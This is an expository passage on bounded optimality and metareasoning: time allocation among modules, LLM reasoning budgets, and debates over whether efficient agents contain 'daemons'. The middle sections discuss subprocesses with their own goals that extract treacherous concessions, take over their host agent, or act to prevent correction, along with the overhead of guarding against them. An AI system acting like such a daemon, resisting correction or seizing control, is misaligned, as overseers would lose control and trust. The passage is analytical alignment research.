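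Zilberstein's solution is to give each module a performance profile that also accounts for the quality of its input. Before the system runs, a compiler uses these profiles to work out the best way to divide any total amount of time among the modules.

In his simplest case, the output of one module feeds into another, as when a repair system makes a diagnosis and then chooses a treatment. With time t, the modules reach qualities of 1 − e^(−at) and 1 − e^(−bt), and the quality of the whole is the sum of the two. The best division of a total time T gives the first module

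(ln a − ln b + bT) / (a + b)

and leaves the rest for the second, as long as neither share comes out negative. At that point an extra moment is worth the same in either module. If a = 2, b = 0.5 and T = 4 minutes, diagnosis should get about 1.35 minutes and treatment 2.65. This yields a total quality of 1.67, against 1.61 for an even split.

For larger systems the problem is NP-complete in the strong sense. It stays hard even when the numbers are moderate, so planning in whole minutes would not rescue it as it rescued the newspaper company. But Zilberstein and Russell showed that an engineer can solve it in time proportional to the size of the system if three conditions hold:

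- The system has the shape of a tree, so no two modules share the result of a third.
- No module has more than some fixed number of inputs.
- Better input to a module always gives better output.

The tree condition rules out many natural designs. If one camera-processing step feeds both a robot's obstacle detector and its map, the engineer can't plan the time for the detector and the map separately, because extra time on the shared step helps both. Zilberstein offers approximate methods for such systems, but they aren't guaranteed to find the best division of time.

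The condition about better input excludes much of what the escape claim is about, although Zilberstein considers it reasonable and desirable. If it holds throughout a system, improving any part by that part's own measure can never make the whole worse. It would fail in a repair system whose engineers scored diagnoses by how specific they were, if the more specific diagnoses were also more often wrong. Giving the diagnosis module more time would then raise its score and lead to worse repairs. An engineer can use the theorem to divide time among parts whose measures already agree with the goal, but making them agree is a separate job.

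Zilberstein notes that in a fully predictable world, a system can fix all its time allocations in advance and still perform optimally. Otherwise, it does better with a monitor that checks actual results and changes in the environment, and decides while the system runs whether more computation is worth the time it takes.

### Estimating what a computation is worth

A monitor like that needs a quick way to estimate the value of computation, and a poor one can itself direct an agent's thinking away from its goal. Some game programs choose a move by simulating many possible continuations. A popular rule for choosing which ones to simulate, known as UCT, comes from work on gambling machines, where every pull pays out. Sezener (2018), in *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning*, explains that the rule fits badly because simulated wins have no value in themselves, and simulations matter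 only because they help the program choose its real move. UCT still favours simulations that tend to go well, so it neglects some that would go badly but give the program more information.

In *Selecting Computations* (2014), Hay and Russell instead derived rules from the expected improvement in the final decision. Their approximations did better than the gambling-machine rules in one-shot decisions and in the board game Go, so the designers could fix this departure by going back to what the simulations were for. Hay and Russell also found a case in which the optimal policy for choosing computations may never reach a decision, which is a good reason to set a budget as well. *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) worked out exactly when gaining information and improving the decision are equivalent.

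Callaway and colleagues point out that the short-sighted policy, which treats each computation as the last, is optimal if each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The true benefit of starting a computation lies between the gain from deciding right after it and the gain from learning everything. Their own weighted estimate uses these two bounds, which are easier to calculate than the true benefit.

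In the earlier example, the agent chooses between A, worth 10, and B, worth 14 or 2. Finding out B's value takes two steps, each of which lowers the final value by 0.5, and the first step reveals nothing on its own. Before these deductions, deciding after the first step gains 0, and learning B's value gains 2. An estimate that weights these gains equally and deducts 0.5 for one step comes to 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 = 0.5. Because the estimate is positive, the agent takes the first step, which it would not have taken under the short-sighted policy.

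Callaway and colleagues tuned such weights by trial on problems where an agent investigates two to five options and then picks one. The tuned policy scored 0.6535 on average, compared with 0.6596 for the optimal policy, 0.60 for the short-sighted one and 0.20 for thinking as long as possible. A general-purpose learning method that started without these estimates scored 0.58 despite far more practice. For larger planning problems, computing the optimal policy would have taken more than six hours, so they could compare their method only with other approximations, and it beat them all.

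They also checked whether the metareasoning was worth the time it took. In their tornado example, an emergency manager has 24 hours and one supercomputer, and each simulation of the storm's effect on a city takes between 15 minutes and 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took a few milliseconds. Even with a generous allowance for that time, the manager lost at most one simulation and made better evacuation decisions than by spreading simulations evenly across the cities. The comparison leaves out the time spent tuning the policy beforehand, which is fair if the manager will use the policy for many storms.

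Sezener suggests that when an agent already reasons well, perfect metareasoning will probably do worse than none because it takes so much computation, while a little metareasoning can do better than either. He compares this to training a neural network. Changing the weights at random takes little computation but is ineffective, and calculating the best possible step each time takes a great deal. The usual method takes many rough steps in about the right direction.

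Even rough metareasoning gets harder when the agent must also learn how its environment works. Godara and Alemán (2024), in *A resource rational account of the explore-exploit dilemma via metareasoning*, studied an agent that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. The number of states in its metareasoning problem grows exponentially with the number of rounds and options. But they proved that an optimal agent of this kind either acts at once or thinks only until its preferred action changes. This rules out a huge number of possibilities and makes good approximations feasible, at least for this family of tasks.

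### Language models that decide how long to think

Since about 2024, researchers have applied the same ideas to language models that reason in writing before they answer. A model writes this reasoning, called a chain of thought, in tokens (words or pieces of words), so the number of tokens is a convenient measure of how long it has thought.

*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024), by De Sabbata and colleagues, uses the value of computation as a training reward. The reward for each chain of thought is its usefulness minus a penalty proportional to its length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) rewarded a model for answering correctly and for keeping to a length stated in its instructions, so that a user can set the budget. Their model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) outperformed GPT-4o at equal reasoning length. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK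 Technical Report* (2025) describes an early use of the same rewards in industry, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

A fixed budget can't adjust to how the reasoning is going. In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small second model to monitor the reasoning model. At the end of a paragraph, this controller issues one of four instructions: carry on, be brief, skip to what is necessary, or stop and answer. The reasoning model itself does not change. In training, the controller received a reward when the final answer was correct, with a bonus for brevity only among correct answers, so cutting the reasoning short brought no reward if the answer was wrong.

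With the reasoning model used in training, the controller raised average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 4.7 percentage points and cut the text by 53.3%. With Qwen3-14B, a model it had never controlled, it raised accuracy by 2.9 points and cut the text by 50.3%. With another unfamiliar model, which had 32 billion parameters, it cut the text by 45.6%, and average accuracy over four benchmarks was 62.1%, compared with 62.3% without the controller. The goal of answering correctly and briefly shaped the controller in advance, and the controller then governed reasoning whose individual steps nobody had checked against that goal.

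Deciding how to share a budget among several problems is a harder test. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave models three mathematics problems at a time, worth one point each, to answer in order within a shared token budget. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to predict how many tokens each problem would need and to skip those not worth attempting. When the hardest problems came first and the budget was 512 tokens, its average score rose from 0.15 to 0.93 out of 3. DeepSeek-V3.2, with 685 billion parameters and no such training, scored 0.49.

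Another of their results shows that a training signal can differ slightly from the goal and still help. The test rewarded only correct answers, but in training their model earned a point only if it had also predicted its resource use correctly. They trained a second version for correct answers alone. With 1,024 tokens, the budget used in training, the second version did slightly better on the hard sets, scoring 1.19 against 1.12. With 512 tokens, a budget neither version had trained on, it scored 0.68 against 0.93. Rewarding the predictions may have slightly lowered scores at the training budget and raised them at the smaller one.

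Without specific training, models seem to allocate their thinking badly. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with point values shown and one budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given (the average correlation between the two orders was 0.68), and point values had almost no effect on how many tokens a question received. On ten-question exams ordered from easy to hard, models spent about a third of their tokens on questions that the same model failed even when it had up to 40,960 tokens for that question alone.

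On five-question exams, this was on average slightly better than dividing the budget equally. On 20-question exams, every model did worse than with an equal split, by 5 points on average. Some of that loss may come from putting many questions in one prompt, since the equal-split condition presented each question separately. Telling the models to plan their budget made them attempt more questions but did not make their choices depend more on how many points each question was worth.

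Fan and colleagues tested preview versions of DeepSeek-V4 and smaller open models, so the strongest current models may well do better. But even frontier models can gain from an explicit step for deciding what to work on. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), adding this step improved results in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across four benchmarks and three frontier models.

Together, these experiments suggest that a goal can govern thinking time quite well through training, but only for the decisions that the training covers. Training a model to solve one problem at a time doesn't teach it which problems are worth its time.

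### When conditions change

The theorems assume that the world stays as it was when the designer measured it, and in the three-rule example a small change spoils the result. At design time, the five-second rule alone and the two-second rule followed by the five-second rule were both worth 0.25. If deadlines then change so that they always fall within the first 5 seconds, an agent with only the five-second rule never finishes in time and gets nothing, while an agent with both rules still gets 0.12. The designer could not have told from the original scores which program would cope better.

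Describing a module by one number causes similar trouble. Suppose a network reads 95% of zip codes correctly and makes all its mistakes on one style of handwriting. As long as the mix of letters stays the same, the average is all a designer needs to plan the sorter's time. If more letters start to arrive in that handwriting, the network's accuracy falls, and the designer cannot tell from the 95% figure how far it could fall. Theorem 7 limits the average loss only on letters like those used for learning, and trained networks often fail in unfamiliar cases.

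Russell and Subramanian themselves called the requirement of a stable environment too restrictive, partly because an agent that learns may change the situations it later meets. In their model, learning happens outside the agent, before it starts work. They noted that an agent that learns as it works may have no lasting best program and may have to keep rewriting itself as it becomes obsolete. It would also have to spend its own time searching for a better program, which brings back the problem that the mail sorter's designer had solved in advance.

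That search may be intractable even for a designer with plenty of time. The efficient method for the mail sorter works because its programs are just ordered lists of rules and the designer knows how likely each deadline is. Russell and Subramanian credit John Binder with the result that any method needs exponentially many questions in the worst case if the designer can only ask about the probability of one deadline at a time. They thought strict bounded optimality would probably be hard to achieve for richer kinds of program. A real system will usually be the best program somebody found, so some of its departures from the goal may be avoidable.

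How people find such programs also matters. Russell and Subramanian expected the details of optimal designs to be "rather arcane" and learning to play a large part in discovering them. Modern training fits that description, since it searches a huge space of programs and keeps those that score well, regardless of how they do it. Christiano thought this kind of search might turn up a reasoner with its own goals. As long as conditions stayed the same, such a reasoner would be worth exactly its measured quality, and Theorem 7 would apply to it as to any other rule. The definition of bounded optimality allows a program that contains such a reasoner, if that program scores highest.

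## The view that efficient agents will contain parts with their own goals

Jessica Taylor wrote two posts on whether the best agents would contain daemons, which are reasoners with goals of their own, and reached different answers. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* dates the posts to 11 and 23 February 2017, when Taylor worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the theory of AI alignment. In the first, Taylor argued that daemons shouldn't be a problem for an ideal agent, and in the second, that an agent that is merely as efficient as possible will contain some.

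### A rocket that also serves the aliens

The first post, *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?*, turns the story of the simulated aliens and the Neptune rocket into a small formal game. A rocket design is a string of ones and zeros. The rocket may or may not reach Neptune, and the design may or may not be treacherous, meaning that it promotes the aliens' values at the agent's expense. The agent wants a working rocket without treachery, but it cares more that the rocket works. The aliens prefer a treacherous one. For example, the agent might value a working rocket without treachery at 10, a treacherous working rocket at 7, and no rocket at 0.

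In Taylor's model, whether a rocket design works depends on a hash function, a procedure that scrambles any string into a random-looking string of fixed length. The rocket works if the hash of its design begins with 100 zeros. Computing a hash takes an instant, but nobody knows how to run a good hash function backwards, so an agent that wants a working design has to keep trying designs. A random design has one chance in 2^100 of working, and an agent that tried a trillion designs a second would need about 40 billion years on average to find one. Treachery is much easier to spot, because a design is treacherous if its first digit is 1 and honest if it is 0.

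The game then has three steps:

1. The aliens see two working designs, one honest and one treacherous. The agent sees neither.
2. The aliens choose a message, which the agent learns by simulating them.
3. The agent chooses a design.

The aliens send the treacherous design. The agent computes its hash, finds the 100 zeros and builds the rocket. The agent can read the first digit, so it has not been fooled. But it has no other working design, and changing the first digit would change the hash and almost certainly ruin the rocket. So it settles for 7 instead of 0.

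Taylor assumes that both sides follow causal decision theory, meaning each picks the action with the best effects given how things already stand. This assumption matters because aliens who could foresee that the agent would refuse any treacherous design might send the honest one, provided they would rather see an honest rocket fly than none.

The danger disappears if the agent can see what the aliens see, because it then builds the honest rocket. Both designs are somewhere in the agent's memory, since it is running the simulation. Taylor thought it strange to call an agent idealized if one of its subprocesses could observe a fact that the agent couldn't.

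The model leaves out the computation needed to find the designs, since the aliens receive them. If the simulated aliens had found them by trial and error, the agent's computer would have done the work, and finding one of each kind would have taken about 2^101 attempts. The agent could have searched only among designs starting with 0 and expected to find an honest rocket in half as many. So the model shows how a subprocess with private knowledge can extract a concession, but it gives the agent no reason to run that subprocess. The agent would have a reason only if the aliens knew some shortcut that it couldn't find or use by itself.

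Taylor did allow for such an exception. Simulating agents with different values might be the most efficient way to work out a fact that isn't about those agents, and there might be no way to learn directly from their thoughts. Taylor called this an interesting failure of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. If the exception were real, agents with certain values could get some knowledge with less computing, and other agents would have to use more computing or make concessions to get it.

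### Running a program without learning what it knows

A commenter on the first post described a more ordinary case. An agent needs to solve a problem of size n, and the exact method takes about 2^n steps. The agent also has an algorithm it only partly understands, which takes about n^2 steps and gives nearly the right answer, with a small bias in an unknown direction. If n is 50 and the computer runs a billion steps a second, the exact method takes 13 days and the approximation takes a few millionths of a second. The commenter thought it could make sense for the agent to treat the approximation as a second agent, presumed hostile, that acts on facts the first doesn't know.

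One response was that the agent must have some reason to trust the approximation, and that reason might let it learn whatever facts the approximation relies on. The reply was that learning them might also take an unreasonable amount of time. Another comment suggested that extracting the knowledge is probably possible but conflicts with running efficiently, and compared the difficulty to P versus NP. Nobody in the discussion offered a proof either way.

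Part of the trouble is that "knowing" a fact can mean either having it on record or understanding what the record implies. An agent can easily record every step of a program it runs, but after a trillion steps it may still have no idea what they imply about rockets. In the hash example, the two designs are stored in memory as plain strings, so finding them would be enough. Taylor's argument requires the agent to understand what its subprocesses have worked out, which can take far more computing than keeping a record.

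Still, assuming that an approximation with a small unknown bias will work against the agent is only a cautious way to plan for the worst case. The bias could be like the chess program's piece count, which stays the same whoever gains from it. This case supports the escape claim but doesn't affect the conflict claim.

### Programs that bet on mathematics

Taylor's example of an algorithm with this problem is logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Taylor and three colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved or refuted. Standard probability theory doesn't help much with these, because it assigns every theorem a probability of 1 from the start, even if finding the proof would take a century.

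Logical induction runs an imaginary market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true and nothing if it turns out false, so a price of 30 cents amounts to a probability of 30%. The traders are programs that read prices and place orders to buy or sell. The algorithm, known as a logical inductor, sets each day's prices so that over time no reasonably fast trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

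Until somebody computes a very distant digit of pi, 10 cents is a sensible price for a share in the statement that the digit is a 7. If one trader's program computes the digit, gets a 7 and orders shares, the inductor raises the price. Its probability for the statement goes up even though its own price-setting procedure never worked out the digit. Taylor's point is that traders "know" some facts before the inductor does, and that at first the inductor can learn these facts only through the trades. The orders are messages from a subprocess, like the design from the aliens.

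A successful trader also gains influence. If it buys ten shares at 10 cents and the digit is a 7, it turns $1 into $10 and can place larger orders next time. A trader containing a reasoner with its own aims could make money on digits of pi, then spend it pushing up the price of a false statement about which rockets are safe. It would lose that money once somebody refuted the statement, which limits the harm on questions that get settled quickly. But if the agent has to act before the answer is known, the loss comes too late. The market admits every trader program that runs fast enough, so nothing keeps such traders out, though this is no evidence that they would get rich.

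Taylor thought it might be possible to design an algorithm that takes account of every logical fact computed while it runs, so that its subprocesses would have no private knowledge. In *Open question*, Christiano considers an easier version of the problem, which concerns the smallest circuit that performs a task. This version is easier because finding the smallest circuit already involves considering every way to get a daemon's knowledge without the daemon.

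### A tree of subagents

In the second post, Taylor still accepted the first argument for some cases but doubted that it held in general. The post describes an agent as a tree, with the main goal at the top and, below it, subagents with subgoals and subagents of their own. An agent trying to reach Neptune might assign the engine to one subagent, which assigns the fuel pump to another. The goal could be corrupted at any level, and Taylor counts a subagent with a corrupted goal as a daemon. One possible source of corruption is error in Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that estimates a quantity by random sampling and is usually somewhat inaccurate when stopped early.

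Small risks add up quickly in a tree of subagents. If every agent has three subagents, a tree with five levels below the top contains 363 of them. If each handover independently has a 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the chance that all 363 end up with the right goal is under 3%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why Taylor expected even the most efficient agents to contain some daemons. An agent could always make corruption rarer by checking more, but at some point the extra checking would use more resources than it saved.

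Taylor called the resources an agent uses to defend itself against daemons an "immune system", and argued that at least one such defence must be compatible with maximal efficiency. Daemons that take over an agent need protection too, because their own subagents can go wrong in the same way. They must either defend themselves or lose control to other daemons. Unless this repeats forever, some agent eventually has defences that work.

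The post compares this to cancer in whales. A cancer can take over a whale, but then it can't gather food, and it would need defences against cancers of its own. Any organism that lives the way whales do has to use some of its resources to resist cancer, so cancer doesn't put whales at a particular disadvantage against rivals that pursue different goals by the same means.

Taylor admitted that this argument isn't very formal. It implies that some agent's defences will eventually work, but that agent might be a daemon that has already taken over from the original one. The whale comparison is also limited, because it concerns competition between species and doesn't help an individual whale that already has cancer.

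The immune system could also be prepared for the wrong threats. Taylor imagines an agent that runs on a real computer but whose goal concerns only an idealized one. On some memory chips, a program can flip stored bits by rapidly and repeatedly reading the rows next to them, an attack known as row hammer. This can't happen on the idealized computer, so the agent would guard against sampling errors but not against subagents using row hammer.

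### What it costs to guard every level

Taylor worked out the overhead of security by analogy with human society. Suppose the world devotes 10% more resources to preventing any nation from taking it over. Each nation uses 10% more to protect itself from its cities, each city does the same against its inhabitants, and so on down to the parts of a cell. The total rises by far more than 10%, because each level's guards also have to cover the guards below them. If the lowest level does 100 units of useful work, the first layer of guarding brings the total to 110 and the second to 121. After five layers the total is 1.61 times the useful work, and after ten it is 2.59 times.

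A long reply to the post considers a case where the overhead grows with the logarithm of the system's complexity, and concludes that this is probably bearable for now. The reply is very likely Paul Christiano's, because its writer recalls giving the orthogonality thesis by far the lowest probability in a poll on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, and being surprised by how confident everyone else was. Christiano (2015) had commented there that he was "pretty surprised by how confident the voters are" and that 99% seemed clearly crazy.

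The logarithm comes from the number of levels in the tree. If every agent has ten subagents, a million parts at the bottom need six levels and a trillion need twelve. If guarding adds 10% at each level, it multiplies the resources needed by 1.77 in the smaller tree and 3.14 in the larger. Compounding like this grows faster than a logarithm, roughly as the number of parts to the power 0.04. The overhead would be logarithmic if each level added a fixed amount. These multipliers look bearable, but they depend heavily on the 10%, which Taylor made up for the illustration. At 50% a level, guarding would multiply the resources needed for the larger tree by about 130.

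Whether an overhead matters also depends on the overheads of rivals. In the 2015 discussion, Christiano imagined two projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, with the more productive one taking over the world. A 5% handicap would reduce a project's chance of winning from 50% to about 48%. On the same assumptions, a project that needed 1.61 times as much computing as its rival would win about 31% of the time, and one that needed 2.59 times as much would win about 17%. If the whale argument is right, the rival has daemons to guard against too, and only the difference between the two overheads matters. Christiano also warned that people easily estimate that one approach to AI is 10% as effective as another when it is really 0.0001% as effective. He therefore preferred to aim for designs whose relative losses shrink to zero as systems grow. According to the reply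 to Taylor, even a logarithmic overhead would be a dealbreaker for proving that a design meets this standard.

The writer of the same reply was much less reassuring about the long run, and found it fairly plausible that daemons contain their own daemons without end. A sophisticated daemon might accept that its own daemons will overtake it, since on average it gains as much by overtaking others. A daemon that used resources to protect itself would lose out to those that didn't. Agents would then pursue a "grand bargain" among whatever values efficient daemons tend to have, and human values would not have a large place in it. The writer thought that if protecting against daemons also carried a logarithmic overhead, the orthogonality thesis would probably be false.

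### Parts that never attempt a takeover

The commenter who pointed out that the brain's visual stream never seems to attempt a takeover concluded more broadly that a well-constructed mind may not develop sophisticated daemons, since many powerful optimization algorithms work without creating any. Blaming daemons for some psychological disorders seemed to this commenter mostly speculation.

The visual system is a fair test in one respect, because it does a huge amount of computing and evolution had good reason to make it efficient. It does not appear to pursue goals of its own, which is evidence against the idea that every large piece of delegated thinking becomes a daemon. But Taylor's argument only requires that some pieces become daemons, and vision may be an unlikely candidate. It represents what is in front of the eyes and has little need to predict how its outputs will affect its own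 future influence. A subprocess that plans would have more use for such predictions. Taylor's argument does not provide a way to identify in advance which subprocesses need guarding, and an agent that could leave its equivalent of vision unguarded would have an overhead of much less than 10% per level.

### A coordinator and its greedy systems

Economists have asked how a brain could manage if its parts pursued their own goals. *Resource Allocation in the Brain* (Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo, 2014) models a coordinator that divides limited resources among three brain systems. One handles a simple movement, such as lifting an object, and the coordinator has full information about its needs. The other two handle harder tasks, such as seeing and hearing, and only they have information about their own needs. Each system's only goal is to perform its own task well, while the coordinator's goal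 is the best total performance.

If vision could get more by asking for more, it would always ask for the maximum, and the coordinator would learn nothing from its requests. The coordinator can prevent this by capping what vision can get and letting the cap depend on hearing's request but never on vision's own. Vision then gains nothing by exaggerating. Alonso and colleagues proved that a suitable pair of caps is optimal among all rules under which a system does best by asking for what it needs, whatever the others do.

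In one of their worked examples, vision and hearing may each need anything from nothing to one unit, with every amount equally likely. Let the total supply be one unit, all of which the movement system could use. The loss on each task is the square of its shortfall. The best cap on vision is then

1/3 − 2/3 × (what hearing needs),

but never less than 0.2, and the same rule applies to hearing with the roles reversed. If hearing needs nothing, vision can have up to a third of a unit. If hearing needs 0.1, vision's cap is about 0.27. Each system always gets the first 0.2 it needs, so easy tasks go perfectly and hard ones suffer. When both need a full unit, a coordinator that knew this would give each of them a third, but the caps hold them to 0.2. Overall, the coordinator does about 20% worse than it would if it knew everyone's needs. Simpler rules that always serve one system first do about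 60% worse.

The coordinator can apply the caps without inspecting any system's thinking. It can send resources to each system at a steady rate and redirect the flow when a system stops using it. Each system takes what arrives until it has enough, and needs no information about the others. This kind of guarding is much simpler than what Taylor had in mind, but it relies on each system having no use for resources beyond what its task requires and not trying to influence the coordinator's later decisions. The simulated aliens might have uses for extra resources and might try to influence those decisions.

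When the same tasks recur, the coordinator raises the cap on a system that needed a lot last time. If the coordinator judged past needs by past requests, a system that planned ahead could still gain by exaggerating its needs in one round to get more in the next. Alonso and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the coordinator learns each system's true needs after every round.

Merging vision and hearing into one system would stop them from competing, and the merged system would split its share between them exactly as the coordinator's goal requires. But it would also use everything it received, leaving nothing for the movement. Alonso and colleagues found that merging is better when seeing and hearing matter little compared with the movement, and that separate systems are better when seeing and hearing matter a lot.

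They expected other economists to ask why a brain would have competing parts at all, if cooperation would be more efficient. One of their answers is that cooperation would take additional neural connections, which use a lot of energy, because each system would have to report its needs to the coordinator or work out when another system needed the resources more. This is probably the best argument that efficiency favours parts with their own goals, since it doesn't depend on anything going wrong. But they assumed selfish systems from the start and left open whether evolution would produce selfish parts, cooperative ones or something in between.

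### The premises that carry the conflict claim

Taylor's prediction assumes that running a reasoner takes fewer resources than extracting its knowledge. Otherwise, an efficient agent would extract the knowledge and drop the reasoner. That assumption is plausible for some problems, but neither the posts nor the comments prove it for any.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue in *Embedded Agency* that a reasoner could arise inside an agent by accident whenever the agent searches a space rich enough to contain other agents. Arbital's *Optimization daemons* gives two conditions that would prevent this: the search is reliably too weak to produce such a reasoner, or the space is too restricted to contain one. Its example of a space that is probably restricted enough is neural networks with three layers, no loops and fewer than a trillion neurons. Modern AI systems have many more layers, so accidental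 reasoners are hard to rule out, but they remain only a possibility.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that the reasoner's goal gives it a reason to act against the agent. In the rocket model this is true by stipulation, since the aliens arrive with their own values and the ability to plan. In the tree, Taylor moves from a corrupted goal to a daemon in a single step. But a fuel-pump subagent that ends up trying to make the pump as light as possible may just design a bad pump. To become an opponent, it would have to understand that the agent might correct it and act to prevent that. Random corruption seems much more likely to produce a subagent that designs a bad pump than one that resists correction.

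Even then, Taylor's conclusion applies only to agents that are as efficient as possible. Taylor suggested that it might be worth giving up some efficiency for better protection, but said that anyone proposing this needs an argument that it wouldn't severely cripple the agent.

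## The view that no single goal stands above the parts

Taylor's tree of subagents has a main goal at the top. Some researchers doubt that real agents have a goal above their parts. On their view, an agent's goal is a summary of what its parts bring about together, so a part that pursues a different goal isn't escaping the control of a higher one.

Doyle proposed an early, related view in *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988). Limited rationality usually means acting on too little information, but Doyle pointed out that it can also mean acting on too much. An agent's beliefs and desires come from different sources and may conflict. When they do, the agent can act rationally only by the standard of a subset of them until it changes some. Suppose a doctor has persuaded a woman to eat less, but her grandmother brought her up never to leave food on her plate. Whatever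 she does at dinner will be rational by one of these standards and irrational by the other. Doyle called acting on such a subset representational self-government, because the action represents the beliefs and desires the agent chose to act on.

Doyle also allowed agents to choose their desires, which economists usually treat as fixed. He noted that many people read about films partly to learn whether people they identify with like those films, and so whether they should too. Still, Doyle's agent selects the attitudes it acts on, either by reasoning or through the fixed rules of its constitution. Later versions of the view mostly do without a separate chooser.

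### Values that reward leaves behind

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed shard theory in 2022 to explain what human values are and how they form. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes values as context-activated influences on decisions, called shards. Say someone visits a friend and tells a joke, and the friend smiles. The smile sets off the brain's reward system, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to visit. After enough events like this, the person has a friendship shard, which favours seeing friends when a situation brings them to mind.

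Different rewards produce different shards. When several are active at once, they compete in something like an auction, each making the person more likely to choose the kind of plan that used to lead to its reward. Someone who gets a dinner invitation while trying to finish a report may feel drawn to both friendship and work. Without the invitation, only the work shard would have been active. In shard theory, no further goal determines which shard ought to win.

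ErisApprentice's *Shard Theory* (2024) compared this account with research on learning in psychology and neuroscience. The account's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make learned values less local. Doyle's film readers seem to be an example of such influence, since they change their tastes by thinking about what other people like.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo made a different complaint in *ricraz's Shortform*. He thought that advocates of shards were so keen to rebut the picture of a rational agent with one goal that they ignored how such an agent could emerge from a collection of shards. His *Value systematization* (2023) describes how this might happen, with an agent learning to represent its old values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Physicists did something similar with beliefs when they came to treat Newton's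 mechanics as a special case of relativity. An agent doing this with values has to trade simplicity against keeping the values it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism.

Someone who values honesty for its own sake might become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only when it increases welfare, and start lying whenever that is useful. In shard terms, a coalition of her other values has left honesty with almost no power. A value that doesn't fit the new scheme may even disappear. If an agent has reduced all its values but one to a single broad value, the remaining one accounts for much of the complexity left in its values, so dropping it would simplify them a lot.

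A commenter asked why any agent would replace its values with a simpler principle. The commenter argued that an agent that cares about three things, and discovers a principle that generates all three, can use the principle as a shortcut and still care about the three things. Ngo replied that the original values often fail to settle what to do. Many people think it is right to pull a lever that diverts a runaway trolley from several people to one, and wrong to push someone onto the tracks. They may also think that using a lever instead of one's hands makes no moral difference. A simpler principle would resolve the conflict, but it might change what they care about. The commenter answered that people do act in such cases, so they must already weigh their values somehow.

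Neither side had evidence about how strong the pull towards simplicity is. Ngo called the idea very speculative and noted that people rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food. He also thought AI systems might systematize less than humans, because they have more room to store complicated values.

### Two members and three pizzas

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, reached a similar view by studying choice. Economists usually describe an agent with a utility function, which ranks all options by giving each a number. A common argument for this is that an agent whose preferences run in a circle will waste resources going round it. Wentworth pointed out that this argument rules out circles but allows gaps, where an agent has no preference between two options and keeps whichever it has.

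His example concerned pizza toppings. In a version with three options, a committee changes its order only if neither of its two members objects, and a member objects only to a change that lowers its own score:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member's score | Mushroom member's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |

A committee that has a plain pizza will trade it for pepperoni or mushroom. Once it has pepperoni, the first member vetoes a change to mushroom, and once it has mushroom, the second vetoes a change to pepperoni. The committee never returns to a pizza it has traded away, so nobody can drain its money by offering it a series of trades.

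No single utility function over the three pizzas describes this behaviour. If pepperoni had higher utility than mushroom, the committee would give up mushroom to get it. If the two had equal utility, the committee would swap mushroom for pepperoni plus a dollar. But if the dollar is worth 0.1 to each member, that swap would lower the mushroom member's score from 1 to 0.1, so that member would object.

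Wentworth argued that for any preferences without circles over a finite number of options, some committee of this kind can represent them. To find the committee, one places the options in a space so that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when the first is higher along every dimension. Each dimension is then one member's utility function. The smallest number of dimensions that works is called the order dimension, and for the pizzas it is two.

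The same method works for agents whose choices depend on their history. Wentworth imagined someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. One can split "New York" into two states, one for each route. The traveller can't move directly between these states, so he has no preference between them, and a committee can represent that missing preference. Financial markets also depend on history that current prices don't show. Even if prices return to earlier levels, wealth may have shifted among traders, and the market as a whole will then hold different investments.

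All this only describes choices, so an agent with gaps in its preferences might have no members inside it, just as a falling stone follows an equation without containing one. Wentworth made a stronger guess about people. He would bet that an AI able to scan the complete wiring of a human brain and work out the preferences in it would find several optimizers negotiating with one another rather than a single one. The mathematics can't settle that bet. It also doesn't cover uncertain outcomes, and Wentworth called extending it to them a wide-open problem.

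### Gains that every member wants

A committee that votes on each offer separately can miss a gain that all its members want. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two offers a two-member committee will receive. One raises the first member's score by 3 and lowers the second's by 1, and the other does the reverse. The member who would lose vetoes whichever offer arrives, so both scores stay at 0. If they had agreed beforehand to accept either offer, each would have gained (3 − 1) / 2 = 1 on average.

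A deal like this makes the committee look more like an agent with one goal. Its choices now match those of a single agent that adds up the two scores after giving each member a weight anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75. If the members also agree to accept offers that raise one score by 3 and lower the other by 2, the weights must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Each further such deal can narrow the range, and an agent that never misses a shared gain might end up with something close to one fixed ranking.

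Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that agents with incomplete preferences play strictly dominated strategies, meaning they follow one plan when they would prefer another available plan. Petersen (2023) disputed this in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He proposed a rule under which the agent looks ahead, considers whole plans, and rules out any plan if it would have preferred another from the start. He proved that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty, and never has to choose against its own preferences.

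In the coin-toss example, Petersen's rule excludes the policy of refusing both offers, because accepting both is better by both scores. The agent avoids this waste without first ranking everything, and it can still choose between accepting both offers and accepting only the one that favours a particular member.

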